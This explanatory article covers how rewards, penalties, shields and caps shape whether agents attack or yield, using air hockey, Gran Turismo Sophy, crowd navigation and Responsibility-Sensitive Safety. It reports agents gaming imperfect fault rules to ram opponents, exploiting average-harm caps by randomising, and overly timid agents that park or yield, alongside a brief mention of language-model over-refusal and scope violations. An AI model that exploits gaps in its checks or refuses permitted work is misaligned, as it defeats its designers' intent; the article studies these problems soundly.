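# Reward and permission design for AI agents that can attack or defend

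## How rewards, penalties and permissions change the choice to attack

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses an action. Many agents now share their surroundings with people or other agents, and some can hinder them. A racing agent can push a rival off the track. An automated car can force its way into a gap, a network defender can disconnect a machine, and a language model with access to a company's software can cancel somebody else's job. Designers discourage harmful attacks mostly by changing the reward that the agent maximises or by changing what the surrounding system lets it do. Either measure can be too strict. A car penalised too heavily for every collision learns to let everyone else go first, and a defender that can't disconnect machines may have no way to stop an intruder who already controls one.

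### Terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which an agent learns from experience which actions are rewarded. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the standard account, in which a *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each situation. A *reward* is a number that measures the value of taking a given action in a given situation, and the agent's goal is to find the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards. "Expected" means weighted by probability, so a large but rare loss can count for less than a small, certain gain. A *penalty* is a negative reward attached to an action or an outcome. The agent can still choose a penalised action, and a reward-maximising agent will do so whenever the gain is larger than the penalty.

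*Permission* is what the surrounding system will let an agent do, whatever its reward. *Assignment* is the set of resources or targets the agent has been told to work on. Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, points out that access control enforces permission, while only process and review enforce assignment, and that permission is usually much broader than assignment. An action that is permitted but falls outside the assignment is a *scope violation*. Some scope violations do no ordinary safety or privacy harm. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) gives the example of reacting to one's own pull request (a proposed change to shared code) without authorisation.

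Designers have to trade off two kinds of failure. *Harmful offence* is an action that sets another party back in a way the designer or the rules do not accept. *Passivity* is giving way, refusing or doing nothing when a legitimate action would have served the task better. In language models, passivity often takes the form of *over-refusal*, which means refusing a legitimate, authorised request.

### When the same act is attack and when it is defence

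The action alone rarely shows whether an agent acted legitimately. A car can block the one behind it by holding its lane or by swerving across to get in the way. A network defender that disconnects a server has done its job if the server is infected, but has caused an outage if it is healthy. Striking first is ordinary good play in a game whose rules allow it, but an act of aggression in most other places. In Kanchi's simulated software pipeline, agents routinely cancel their own jobs, but cancelling a peer's job is a violation.

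A moving robot cannot guarantee that it will obey a "no collisions" rule, because someone else may run into it. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) describe the usual solution, which they call legal or passive safety. Designers weaken the rule so that unavoidable violations caused by others do not count as the agent's fault. An *at-fault penalty* applies the same idea to the reward by penalizing the agent only for harm that the designer's detector attributes to it.

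This makes both failures harder to measure than they look. A raw count of collisions mixes those the agent caused with those it suffered, and a count of zero can mean either that the agent drove very well or that it never drove at all.

### Reward weights as a playing style

Air hockey gives a clean view of what the weights do, because nobody gets hurt and the rules are short. In the Robot Air Hockey Challenge 2023, research teams wrote controllers for a simulated robot arm that played 15-minute matches against another team's arm. SpaceR, a robotics group at the University of Luxembourg, trained three agents with the same algorithm, network and inputs, and gave each a different reward. Orsula (2024), in *Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, lists them:

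| Style | Goal scored | Goal conceded | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced (default) | +2/3 | −1 | −1/3 |
| Aggressive | +1 | −1 | −1/3 |
| Defensive | 0 | −1 | −1/3 |

Orsula found that weighting goals scored and goals conceded equally produced risky play, even though both count the same in the match score. The agent kept its mallet near the centre of the table to intercept the puck and conceded goals as a result, especially against unfamiliar opponents. Cutting the reward for scoring to 2/3 made the default agent slightly more defensive.

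Suppose a move forward adds $p$ to the chance of scoring next and $q$ to the chance of conceding next. With weights of +1 on scoring and −1 on conceding, the move raises the expected reward whenever $p > q$. With weights of +2/3 and −1, it does so only when $p > 1.5q$. With a weight of 0 on scoring, it does so only if it also makes conceding less likely.

The penalty in the fault column discourages passivity. A robot commits a fault when the puck stays on its side for more than 15 seconds, and it loses a point for every three faults, so the penalty of −1/3 per fault matches the rules. Without it, the defensive agent could guard its goal by keeping the puck.

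SpaceR's reward is *sparse*, meaning that the agent receives it only in a few defined states, here a goal or a fault. A *dense* reward scores many states and actions at every step. *A Retrospective on the Robot Air Hockey Challenge* (Liu, Günster and colleagues, 2024) describes one from the rival team Air-HocKIT, whose hitting agent earned a small reward for moving towards the puck, a larger one for the puck's speed after contact, and a reward in the thousands for a goal. SpaceR's reward is also a *relative objective*, one that rises when a rival does worse, because the agent loses a point whenever the opponent scores. Orsula did not also reward the agent for the opponent's faults. Those depend on the opponent's behaviour, so the agent could have been rewarded for something it had not caused.

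In matches, SpaceR played the balanced agent by default, switched to the aggressive one when behind and to the defensive one when well ahead, and finished second of seven teams. That result reflects the performance of the whole system. Orsula describes the three styles in words but gives no scores of one against another, so the table is good evidence of the direction in which the weights change behavior but poor evidence of by how much.

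### A worked example: yield, contest or ram

An aggressive air hockey player is only taking a risk with its own goal. On a road or a racetrack the designer wants an agent that competes and stops short of harm, which means that some middle option has to come out on top. The following example is invented, and its numbers have no source. An agent meets a rival at a narrow gap and can do one of three things:

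| Action | Task reward | Chance of a collision | Chance of a collision that is its own fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | 2 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Contest fairly | 6 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Ram | 8 | 0.45 | 0.40 |

With no penalty, the agent rams. If each collision subtracts $c$ from its reward, yielding is worth $2 - 0.02c$, contesting $6 - 0.20c$ and ramming $8 - 0.45c$. Contesting beats ramming when $0.25c > 2$, or $c$ is above 8, and beats yielding when $0.18c < 4$, or $c$ is below about 22. A designer who sets $c$ to 5 therefore gets an agent that rams, and one who sets it to 30 to be safe gets an agent that always yields. Gran Turismo Sophy, a racing agent, showed this pattern under its designers' collision penalties.

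The upper limit is so low because the agent is penalized for collisions it did not cause. Nine in ten of the fair contester's crashes are someone else's fault, and it can avoid the penalty for them only by yielding. Penalizing the agent only for collisions it causes removes most of the fair contester's penalty. The values become $2$, $6 - 0.02c$ and $8 - 0.40c$, and contesting is best for any $c$ from about 5 to 200.

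That width depends on the detector that assigns the fault:

| What the penalty charges for | Contesting fairly is best for $c$ between |
|---|---|
| Every collision | 8 and 22 |
| At-fault collisions, perfect detector | 5 and 200 |
| At-fault collisions, but the detector misses nine rammings in ten | 100 and 200 |
| At-fault collisions, but the detector also blames the agent for half of the innocent ones | 6 and 40 |

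If a detector misses nine in ten rammings, the rammer is penalised for only 0.04 collisions per encounter, so the penalty must be twenty times larger to deter ramming. If the detector instead missed nine in ten of all at-fault collisions, including those caused by the fair contester, the designer could restore the old behaviour by multiplying the penalty by ten. The harm comes from missing one kind of fault more often than another. False blame is also harmful, because it penalises fair contests again.

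In practice the designer doesn't have the table of chances and has to find the usable range by trial and error. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) measured how hard that search can be in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent had to reach a goal in a video-game arena while keeping a marker in view 90% of the time and staying out of lava 99% of the time. They trained it with seven penalty weights for each requirement, 49 combinations in all, and only two produced an agent that met both requirements and still did the task well. When they added a third requirement, about running out of energy, none of the 343 combinations did. Agents ignored the requirements when the weights were too low and were distracted from the task when the weights were too high. The study used one small environment and a coarse grid, and a finer search might have found more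 working combinations, but the difficulty still grew quickly with the number of requirements.

Sometimes no collision penalty makes a fair contest the best choice. Suppose the reward for a fair contest in the invented example falls from 6 to 4, and every collision is penalised again. Contesting now beats ramming only when the penalty $c$ is above 16, and beats yielding only when $c$ is below about 11, so as $c$ rises the agent switches directly from ramming to yielding. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, prove that the same thing happens in a continuous problem: minimise $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ while keeping $\sin x$ below some limit. Every penalty weight under 1 gives an answer that ignores the limit, every weight over 1 drives $\sin x$ to zero, and no weight gives an answer at the limit. In the invented example, switching to a perfect at-fault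 penalty makes contesting best again, even at the lower reward, for $c$ from about 11 to 100.

### Removing the action

A designer can also remove the harmful action from the agent's options. Without "ram", the agent contests fairly, 6 against 2, and the designer has no penalty to tune. *VAM* (2026), a chess study, connects this to penalties: a finite penalty for a forbidden move only discourages it, but as the penalty grows without limit, the probability that the best policy plays the move goes to zero.

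*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) uses the term *shield* for a filter that keeps an agent from taking unsafe actions. The designer computes the shield in advance from a formal statement of what must never happen and a simplified model of the environment. The shield then either gives the agent a list of safe actions before each choice or corrects the agent's chosen action if it is unsafe. It has to look ahead, because a car heading for a cliff must brake long before the edge. Krasowski and colleagues sort later methods into three groups: masking, which lets the agent choose only among safe actions; replacement, which swaps an unsafe action for a safe one; and projection, which substitutes the safe action closest to the one the agent chose.

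These methods work only if a machine can recognise an action as harmful before it happens. That may be easy for a software command such as "delete this server". Ramming another car in a race is harder to recognise, because the same steering angle and speed would have been a fair defence of the racing line half a second earlier. The hard guarantee that Krasowski and colleagues describe requires a model of every safety-relevant part of the system and its surroundings, so it is unavailable where no such model exists.

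The method also tends to make agents passive. A sound checker never passes an unsafe action, but as a result it rejects some safe ones. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) adds that errors in a shield can rule out the best safe action. If the filter in the invented example cannot distinguish a firm contest from a ramming, it blocks both, and the agent yields every time. An agent trained behind a shield also has little reason to learn to avoid the forbidden act, so the shield has to stay in place after training. Designers can combine shields with penalties. In Krasowski and colleagues' tests on two standard control tasks, penalizing the agent each time the safety check intervened improved training.

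### Capping the harm

Instead of pricing harm, a designer can set a limit on it and ask for the best performance within the limit:

$$\max_{\pi} J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $J_R(\pi)$ is the total reward it can expect, $J_C(\pi)$ is the total harm it can expect, and $d$ is the cap. A common way to solve this is the Lagrangian form, which *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states as

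$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \left[ J_R(\pi) - \lambda \left( J_C(\pi) - d \right) \right]$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ works like the penalty $c$, except that training adjusts it. While the policy exceeds the cap, $\lambda$ rises and the penalty for harm grows. When the policy is well under the cap, $\lambda$ falls and the task reward counts for more again. Ramirez and colleagues note that an ordinary fixed penalty is the special case in which training never updates $\lambda$.

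In the invented example, with the reward for a fair contest back at 6, a cap of 0.20 collisions per encounter makes contesting fairly the best policy. Roy and colleagues point out that the best policy under a cap may have to randomise. At a cap of 0.10, the agent contests in 44% of encounters and yields in the rest. At 0.30, it contests in 60% and rams in 40%, because the cap limits only average harm and a reward-maximising agent uses the full allowance when that earns more reward. Counting only at-fault collisions reduces this problem, but a cap of 0.05 still lets the agent ram about one time in thirteen.

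When a fair contest earns only 4, a cap on collisions doesn't make it the best choice either. An agent that is free to randomise would ram in 42% of encounters and yield in the rest, averaging 4.5 with the same 0.20 collisions as a fair contest. Ramirez and colleagues are right that a constraint can reach solutions that no fixed weight reaches, but this assumes that the agent cannot randomise between ramming and yielding to avoid the middle option.

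A cap requires a measurable harm. Roy and colleagues use costs that are 1 when a named behaviour occurs and 0 otherwise, so the cap is a plain rate, such as "in lava at most 1% of the time". Collisions suit this method well, but intimidation or an unfair advantage would be much harder to count. A bad detector can also let a harmful policy pass. If it misses nine rammings in ten, it records only 0.04 at-fault collisions per encounter for a policy of ramming every time, which is under a cap of 0.05.

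Ramirez and colleagues' best argument for caps is that they make designers accountable. Outsiders can check a stated limit, and raising it is a visible decision, whereas someone who lowers a penalty weight can call it tuning. The researchers accept that penalties are fine for soft preferences, and that a policy that stays within a limit on its training data may exceed it on new data. Liu and colleagues found a similar weakness in penalties in the air hockey challenge, where agents trained with them could respect the robot's safety limits in familiar situations but fail catastrophically in unfamiliar ones. Teams that built more of the limits into engineered control modules complied better.

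## Gran Turismo Sophy: penalties for collisions in racing

Sony AI spent much of 2021 searching by trial and error for a collision penalty that would let a racing agent compete without ramming other cars. The agent, Gran Turismo Sophy (GT Sophy), drove in *Gran Turismo Sport*, a PlayStation 4 racing simulator made by Polyphony Digital. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes the finished system. *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (Sony AI, 2022) covers the earlier versions that failed.

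Small accidental touches are common in racing and don't always lead to a penalty. Referees called stewards review incidents and decide whether a driver deserves one. The game then slows the penalised car to 100 km/h in certain zones. GT Sophy received a signal whenever it touched another car, but the signal didn't show who was to blame or whether a steward would have penalised the contact.

### A reward for overtaking

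Ten times a second, GT Sophy chose how to steer and how hard to accelerate or brake. Its main reward was for the distance it covered along the track, with penalties for leaving the course or hitting a wall. With these rewards alone, it learned to drive fast but not to compete with other cars. Wurman and colleagues found that it learned to follow a fast opponent and keep collecting the reward for distance, because overtaking risked a crash.

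They therefore added a relative objective. For every opponent within 40 metres ahead or 20 metres behind, the agent earned reward in proportion to the ground it gained and lost reward in proportion to the ground the opponent gained. Because losing ground reduced its reward, the agent couldn't collect the bonus repeatedly by dropping back and passing again, and it had a reason to defend its position. But the bonus also rewarded anything that slowed a nearby rival, including a shove, so the collision penalties had to outweigh the reward gained by shoving.

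### From giving way to ramming

In the first tests against Polyphony Digital's best drivers, the agent was penalized for every collision, whoever caused it. It was sometimes too cautious, braking while another car was passing it, braking needlessly when following, and giving way when opponents came near. Sony AI attributes this partly to penalizing the agent for other drivers' mistakes. The team also worried that human opponents would notice this caution and exploit it, since they could make the agent yield by driving at it.

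To see the effect more clearly, the team trained an agent with very large collision penalties. It pulled over, waited for the other cars to pass, and then drove alone.

The obvious remedy was an at-fault penalty. The team first considered training a classifier on labelled collisions to predict which driver had caused a collision, but it had too few examples. So it wrote rules by hand, using the examples it had and conversations with stewards. Under every version, the agent found a way to hit opponents that the rules didn't cover. Wurman and colleagues likewise report that as they tried to model blame more accurately, stewards and test drivers judged the resulting policies much too aggressive.

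The passing bonus helps explain why. If the fault rule doesn't penalize one kind of contact, the bonus rewards the agent for gaining ground that way. A training run includes so much driving that the agent will probably make that contact by chance at some point, and the reward will then reinforce it. The fault rule resembles the detector in the earlier worked example, which misses most rammings, except that here training steers the agent toward the contact the rule misses.

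Just over a week before their first public race on 2 July 2021, the agents drove against Polyphony Digital's staff again. They crashed into opponents to push them out of the way and blocked too aggressively when anyone tried to pass. The feedback was that stewards would disqualify the agents from the real event.

### The three-part penalty

In the week that remained, Sony AI changed the reward, trained a new batch of agents and picked the best. The new collision penalty was the sum of three terms:

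| Term | When the agent pays | How much |
|---|---|---|
| Any-collision | It touches another car, whoever is to blame | A small fixed amount |
| Rear-end | It touches a car that is ahead of it | An amount proportional to the square of the relative speed |
| Unsporting-collision (Sarthe track only) | It rear-ends or sideswipes a car on a straight, or collides in a curve without having been hit from behind | A further fixed amount |

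The any-collision term closes the loopholes by penalizing every contact. It had to stay small because a large one had already produced an agent that parked. But a small flat penalty deters a heavy shunt no more than a light brush, and an agent might accept it to gain a place.

The rear-end term deals with the heavy shunt. In simplified notation it is

$$R_{\text{rear}} = -\sum_i c_i \, a_i \, \lVert v - v_i \rVert^2$$

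where $c_i$ is 1 if the agent is touching car $i$ and 0 otherwise, $a_i$ is 1 if car $i$ is ahead, and $v$ and $v_i$ are the two cars' velocities. Hitting a car at a relative speed of 50 km/h costs a hundred times as much as nudging it at 5 km/h. Two cars running nose to tail at 300 km/h have almost no relative speed, so the agent can still follow closely without risking much. Wurman and colleagues singled out rear-end collisions because they were among the commonest ways to make an opponent lose control and to earn a steward's penalty.

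The third term was for the Circuit de la Sarthe, where the agents drove a car that can exceed 300 km/h. Avoiding collisions at that speed was especially hard to learn, and raising the any-collision penalty made the agent very timid. The unsporting-collision term increases the penalty only for contacts that the agent probably caused. It is a crude hand-written fault rule: in a curve, it counts every collision as the agent's fault unless the agent was hit from behind. Contacts that this rule misses still incur a smaller penalty, whereas those missed by the earlier rules incurred none.

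Wurman and colleagues later tested the design by removing parts of it. They raced the altered agents on the Sarthe track in teams of four against copies of the finished GT Sophy, and averaged each result over ten seven-lap races. Without parts of the collision penalty, the agents became notably more aggressive, and the test drivers and stewards judged them much too unsportsmanlike.

### The races of July and October 2021

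Four copies of GT Sophy raced four of the world's best *Gran Turismo* drivers on three tracks. The eight finishing places earned 10, 8, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, and the race at Sarthe counted double. The humans won 86 to 70 in July. Sony AI counted two collision infractions and one warning for the agents, and one infraction for the humans.

After a week of work, agents that stewards would have ejected raced more or less within the rules, but they were now somewhat too soft. In Nature's *Peer Review File*, which contains the referees' comments and the team's replies, the team describes the July agent as timid around other cars. On Sarthe, it once slowed down and moved over to let Tomoaki Yamanaka, one of the four human drivers, pass. Timidity only partly explains the defeat, since the agents also started badly and had trouble closing on a car 50 to 70 metres ahead.

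For the rematch on 21 October, the team used a larger neural network, better practice scenarios and a better set of training opponents, and made small changes to the rewards. GT Sophy won by 104 to 52. On Sarthe, which had the most incidents of the three races, stewards gave the agents two penalties for excessive contact and the humans one penalty and two warnings. These counts are far too small to show which side drove more cleanly, but they suggest that the agents' gain of 34 points didn't come from a return to ramming.

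The start at Sarthe needed a separate compromise. Eight copies of GT Sophy could get through the first chicane fairly smoothly, but when humans were in the field, the cars always bumped each other a good deal. After trying many variations of the reward, the team used one policy for the first 2,100 metres and a slightly more competitive one after that. Even so, the agent that started in front collided with a human driver in the first chicane, slid off and fell to last place, but recovered to win.

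J. Christian Gerdes, an automated-racing researcher and one of the referees, thought GT Sophy hardly needed to be good at passing on two of the tracks in the July races. It was so much faster over a lap that once in front it stayed there. He would have liked to see it race at the humans' pace. The speed advantage also makes the races a weaker test of sportsmanship, because a much faster car can wait for a clean pass and the agent might behave differently if contact were the only way through.

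### Why better driving reduced the timidity

The final reward still included a penalty for every collision, which had made the first agents give way. According to Sony AI, the later agents avoided this timidity because they drove better around other cars and trained against better opponents.

A collision penalty discourages close driving only in proportion to the chance of a collision. An agent that can't predict where its rival will be in half a second has to leave a wide gap, but a skilled one can drive alongside with little risk. If practice cuts the chance of contact during a pass from one in five to one in fifty, the expected penalty for the pass falls tenfold, even though the penalty for each collision stays the same.

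Some of the improvement came from changing how the agent perceived its opponents. An early version used up to two dozen virtual rays, each measuring the distance to the nearest car in its path. The rays could miss cars that were between them, and the agent couldn't tell from distance alone whether the car ahead was braking. A second version divided the surroundings into a grid and recorded the speed and position of the car in each cell, but it missed any car that shared a cell with a nearer one, and its readings changed abruptly whenever a car crossed between cells. The final version used two lists, one of cars ahead and one of cars behind, each ordered from nearest to farthest and giving every car's position, velocity and acceleration. The team also used larger networks and made the agent practise difficult situations such as crowded starts.

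Sony AI illustrated the result by plotting how much future reward the agent predicted for each combination of steering and throttle. With an opponent right beside GT Sophy on a straight, the predicted reward was still high for driving straight ahead and dropped sharply only for steering into the other car, so closeness alone no longer deterred the agent.

The change from July to October is the best evidence for this explanation, because the driving improved a lot while the reward changed only a little. But the network, the scenarios and the opponents changed too, so it's impossible to tell how much each change contributed to the improvement.

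### Training opponents

Training GT Sophy only against copies of itself, the simplest method for a competitive agent, worked badly. A human entering a difficult corner may brake a fraction of a second earlier than GT Sophy would. An agent trained only against its copies hasn't learned to allow for this, so it hits the human's car from behind and receives the penalty. The team therefore trained GT Sophy against a mix of hand-picked earlier agents and the slower drivers built into the game.

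To measure how much the mixture of opponents mattered, the researchers trained five agents from scratch against each of three populations and kept the last policy from each run rather than choosing the best one. The agents then raced four against four on Sarthe against the October GT Sophy. The researchers scored each group on its team's share of the 39 points in a race, where 19.5 was a tie, and on its number of "questionable collisions", a rough count of contacts that the agents may have caused.

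Agents trained against the usual mixture did best on both scores. Those trained only against the built-in drivers had middling team scores and caused many collisions. Those trained against earlier agents that often caused accidents learned to stay away from other cars, so they were not very competitive. Sony AI calls this "learned helplessness".

Keeping away from other cars is a sensible response to a collision penalty when the other drivers are reckless, because being near them carries a high risk of collision whatever the agent does. It became a problem when the agents kept doing it in a race against better-behaved opponents. A designer who saw only that race might have blamed the penalty and reduced it, when the actual cause was the reckless drivers in training.

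Collisions by agents trained against the built-in drivers are harder to interpret. Wurman and colleagues say that these agents learned to be too aggressive. Sony AI puts more weight on inexperience, saying the built-in drivers behaved too much alike for the agents to learn how to handle anyone else. A count of questionable collisions can't show whether an agent is too aggressive or too inexperienced, though aggression might call for a larger penalty and inexperience for more varied practice.

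### What the stewards could judge

Stewards weigh the context of an incident, including what the contact did to the cars afterwards. The reward depended on only two successive observations, normally a tenth of a second apart, so it could reflect how hard the agent hit another car but not whether that car then spun off. If the other car lost ground after the contact, this added to the agent's passing bonus for as long as that car stayed in range.

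The published reward also has no penalty for blocking without contact, although Polyphony Digital's drivers had complained about blocking. The passing bonus favours such blocks, and the any-collision term discourages blocking only when it is likely to end in a crash.

People filled these gaps by choosing among the trained agents. Each training run produced many slightly different policies with different strengths. The team filtered thousands of them by lap time, collisions and time off the course, then gave the remaining ones a set of driving tests. A committee reviewed the results and videos and picked the policies that seemed most competitive and best behaved. These policies raced each other, and the finalists then raced Polyphony Digital's test drivers, whose opinions counted in the final choice.

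One referee objected that human expertise had entered at almost every stage. The team replied, in Nature's review file, that this was unavoidable with a goal as imprecise as sportsmanship. Both points seem right, so the reward alone doesn't explain the behaviour seen in October. It still explains much of it, since the agents trained on the mixed population did well on both scores in the opponent experiment without any hand-picking.

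Human judgement is only a rough measure of how well an agent races. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) asked ten people who knew the game to compare pairs of agents by how well they met the goal of winning races while obeying the rules and being a good sport. The raters agreed with one another about 79% of the time.

### GT Sophy since 2021

According to Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026), GT Sophy appeared in *Gran Turismo 7* on four circuits in February 2023 and became a permanent feature that November, with more than 340 cars on nine tracks. A March 2025 update let players set up their own races against it, and a paid expansion that December added version 3.0. Peter Wurman, who led the project, told Digital Trends that Polyphony Digital wanted the agent to be a model of racing style. The exhibition version sometimes put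 two wheels on the grass, which was legal but unrealistic, so the team encouraged the later agent to stay within the lines.

The collision penalty has changed too. The later GT Sophy reward that Ma and colleagues list has a constant penalty for any collision, plus a second penalty, based on the square of the relative velocity, that applies only when the agent is at fault under a rule. Sony AI has thus gone back to assigning blame, but only for part of the penalty.

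Ma and colleagues tested whether a language model could design the reward functions instead. They gave GPT-4o a one-sentence description of the goal and had it write the functions. GPT-4.1 compared the resulting agents, and a person commented on the best one after each of four rounds. An agent counted as valid if it spent no more time touching other cars or off the course than the worst of five GT Sophy agents. In ten runs, all ten final agents were valid, and three finished higher on average than GT Sophy. When a language model replaced the human commentator, only three were valid and one beat GT Sophy. Newer models may need less help.

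The test is also easier to pass than a steward's review. The agents started last against 19 built-in drivers, so they had few chances to block anyone. Contact time also includes every touch, regardless of fault.

The model included something to discourage collisions in all 200 of the reward functions that Ma and colleagues examined, but setting the weights was harder. The researchers took the rewards from two poor runs and adjusted their weights until both rewards agreed almost perfectly with the reward from the best run. One of the retrained agents then finished higher in its races but collided more often.

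## Automated cars: how assertively to drive among people

Early versions of GT Sophy gave way because their designers had penalized collisions too heavily. A robot that moves among people can become just as passive without that penalty if it assumes that nobody will make room for it. Assuming that others will yield is dangerous in traffic, because a car will eventually meet someone who doesn't. Designers of automated cars therefore have to decide how much cooperation a car may expect.

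### The freezing robot problem

Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, described a robot whose planner, the software that picks its path, does not account for people's cooperation in avoiding collisions. Once a crowd is complex enough, the planner rates every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops.

A planner of this kind predicts each person's path separately, as if the robot weren't there, and then looks for a route that avoids all the predicted positions. The further ahead it looks, the less certain its predictions become. Eventually the areas people might occupy cover the whole space in front of the robot. The robot then either freezes or swerves onto a more or less arbitrary path, which Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, warns can be dangerous.

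Trautman argues that better prediction, which many researchers had worked on, doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the planner predicts exactly where each person is heading, and several people are walking towards the robot shoulder to shoulder. With no gap between them, the robot has to go all the way round, even though they would have let it through. In one cafeteria run, a robot hit the wall while steering out of people's way.

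Trautman's remedy is to predict everyone's movements together, including the robot's. People get through crowds because each of them gives way a little. His method, interacting Gaussian processes, starts with a separate probability distribution over possible paths for each person and for the robot. It then combines these into a joint distribution that makes combinations of paths unlikely if they lead to a collision. A route straight through the line of people becomes plausible again, because the planner now pairs it with paths in which they step aside. The robot follows its own part of the joint prediction.

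Trautman tested this over 488 runs in a Caltech dining hall at peak hours. In crowds of nearly one person per square metre, the best version, which also allowed for several possible destinations per person, did about as well as people steering the robot by remote control. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. In this setting the passive assumption was also less safe, so dropping it involved no trade-off. However, walkers can step round a slow robot at the last moment, and a car at 70 km/h gives them far less time.

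### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A car needs some limit on what it expects of other drivers. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed one called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), developed at Mobileye, an automated-driving technology company. RSS is a mathematical version of the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care not to harm others.

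RSS doesn't promise that a car will never crash, because other drivers can still hit it. The aim is that the car never causes a crash and can cope with other people's reasonable mistakes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues built the model from five rules:

- Don't hit the car in front.
- Don't cut in recklessly.
- Don't take the right of way if others haven't given it.
- Be careful where you can't see far.
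- If you can avoid a crash without causing another, you must.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also wanted the rules to permit useful driving. They reject defining "being careful" as never making anyone else slow down, because a car that changed lanes only when nobody else had to adjust would block traffic in most places. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) translates RSS into formal logic and describes it as an obligation to avoid aggressive driving combined with a permission to drive assertively. Permission here means what a society accepts, which may differ from what the car's software allows.

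### How far behind is safe

The simplest part of RSS concerns one car following another. Its safe distance assumes a bad but plausible case. The car ahead brakes as hard as the model allows. The follower takes a moment to respond, and may even be accelerating during that time, and then brakes at some guaranteed minimum rate. The gap has to be long enough for both to stop without touching:

$$d_{\min} = \left[ v_r \rho + \tfrac{1}{2} a_{\text{acc}} \rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\, a_{\text{acc}})^2}{2 b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2 b_{\max}} \right]_+$$

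Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, $\rho$ is the response time, $a_{\text{acc}}$ is the rear car's maximum acceleration during that time, $b_{\min}$ is the minimum braking the rear car will then apply, and $b_{\max}$ is the maximum braking assumed for the front car. The plus sign means a negative result counts as zero.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) when the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s². The follower accelerates at 2 m/s² during its 0.5 s response time, then brakes at 4 m/s². It covers 10.25 m and reaches 21 m/s before braking, then needs another 55.1 m to stop, while the car ahead stops in 25 m. The safe gap is therefore 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 m. If the follower can guarantee braking at 6 m/s², its braking distance falls to 36.75 m and the safe gap to 22 m.

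| Change to the assumptions | Safe gap | Time to cover it at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.4 m | 2.0 s |
| The follower brakes at 6 m/s² instead of 4 | 22.0 m | 1.1 s |
| The car ahead brakes at no more than 6 m/s² instead of 8 | 32.0 m | 1.6 s |
| The response takes 1 s instead of 0.5 | 56.5 m | 2.8 s |
| The car ahead can stop instantly | 65.4 m | 3.3 s |

The assumed values thus determine how assertively the car may drive. If every car is 5 m long and keeps exactly the minimum gap, a lane carries about 1,600 cars an hour with the 40 m gap and about 2,700 with the 22 m gap. But if a car's gap is based on braking at 6 m/s² and it manages only 4 on a wet road, it is following 18 m too closely. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that treating every car ahead as stationary would prevent a normal flow of traffic. They want regulators to set the values, with different ones for wet or icy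 roads and for human drivers.

The same definitions can be used to assign blame. When the gap becomes shorter than the safe distance, the follower may take its response time but must then brake at least at the guaranteed rate until the gap is safe again. If it has stopped, it must not start. A follower that does this can't hit the car ahead unless that car reverses or brakes harder than the assumed maximum. After a crash, an investigator can check which car failed to respond properly from the moment the gap became unsafe, and that car is to blame. Sony AI had no comparable definition when it tried to write fault rules for racing.

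### One policy with many driving styles

RSS limits what a car may do but doesn't specify how it should drive within those limits. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, let simulated drivers learn this from one another. Gigaflow, the simulator they developed at Apple, puts up to 150 road users on a map. One neural network controls them all, from pedestrians to trucks, and trains without any human driving data. A full training run covers 1.6 billion km and takes under ten days on a single machine with eight graphics processors.

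Each driver earns reward for reaching its destination and the points on the way, for moving forward and for keeping to its lane. It loses reward for collisions (more at high speed), for leaving the road, for crossing a stop line on red, for reversing and for harsh acceleration. In simplified form,

$$R = \sum_k \alpha_k R_k$$

where each $R_k$ is one of these terms and $\alpha_k$ is its weight. At the start of every episode, Gigaflow draws a new set of weights at random for each driver and gives them to the network as an input. A driver with a small collision weight gains more by squeezing into a tight gap than one with a large weight, so the network learns both styles and when to use each. After training, a designer can make the same network cautious or aggressive by changing the weights it receives. SpaceR needed three separately trained agents to get three styles of air hockey.

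Drivers in Gigaflow can't see one another's reward weights, so each has to allow for the chance that another driver puts little weight on avoiding collisions or obeying red lights. Gigaflow also makes up to 5% of drivers occasionally blind to other vehicles, and makes up to 10% brake sharply for no reason. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues wanted a driver that stays safe without needing other people's cooperation, which guards against the risk in Trautman's approach.

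The reward for forward movement produced policies that were better at avoiding gridlock. Drivers also receive a small penalty for every moment they are moving, which makes them more willing to wait at a junction. Red lights in training never last longer than 10 seconds because the learning method gives less weight to later rewards, and a long wait could make running the light worthwhile even for a driver that is heavily penalized for it.

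The trained policy beat the best previous systems on three driving benchmarks, CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, although each of those systems was designed for a single benchmark. In Waymax it had 187 collisions in 44,097 short scenarios based on recorded traffic. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed all 187 and judged five to be avoidable and the policy's fault. In most of the others, another simulated car hit the policy's car and the policy could not have avoided it, or the scenario began with a collision already under way. They judged none of the 15 collisions in nuPlan avoidable. The researchers were assessing their own system, but they released videos of the incidents.

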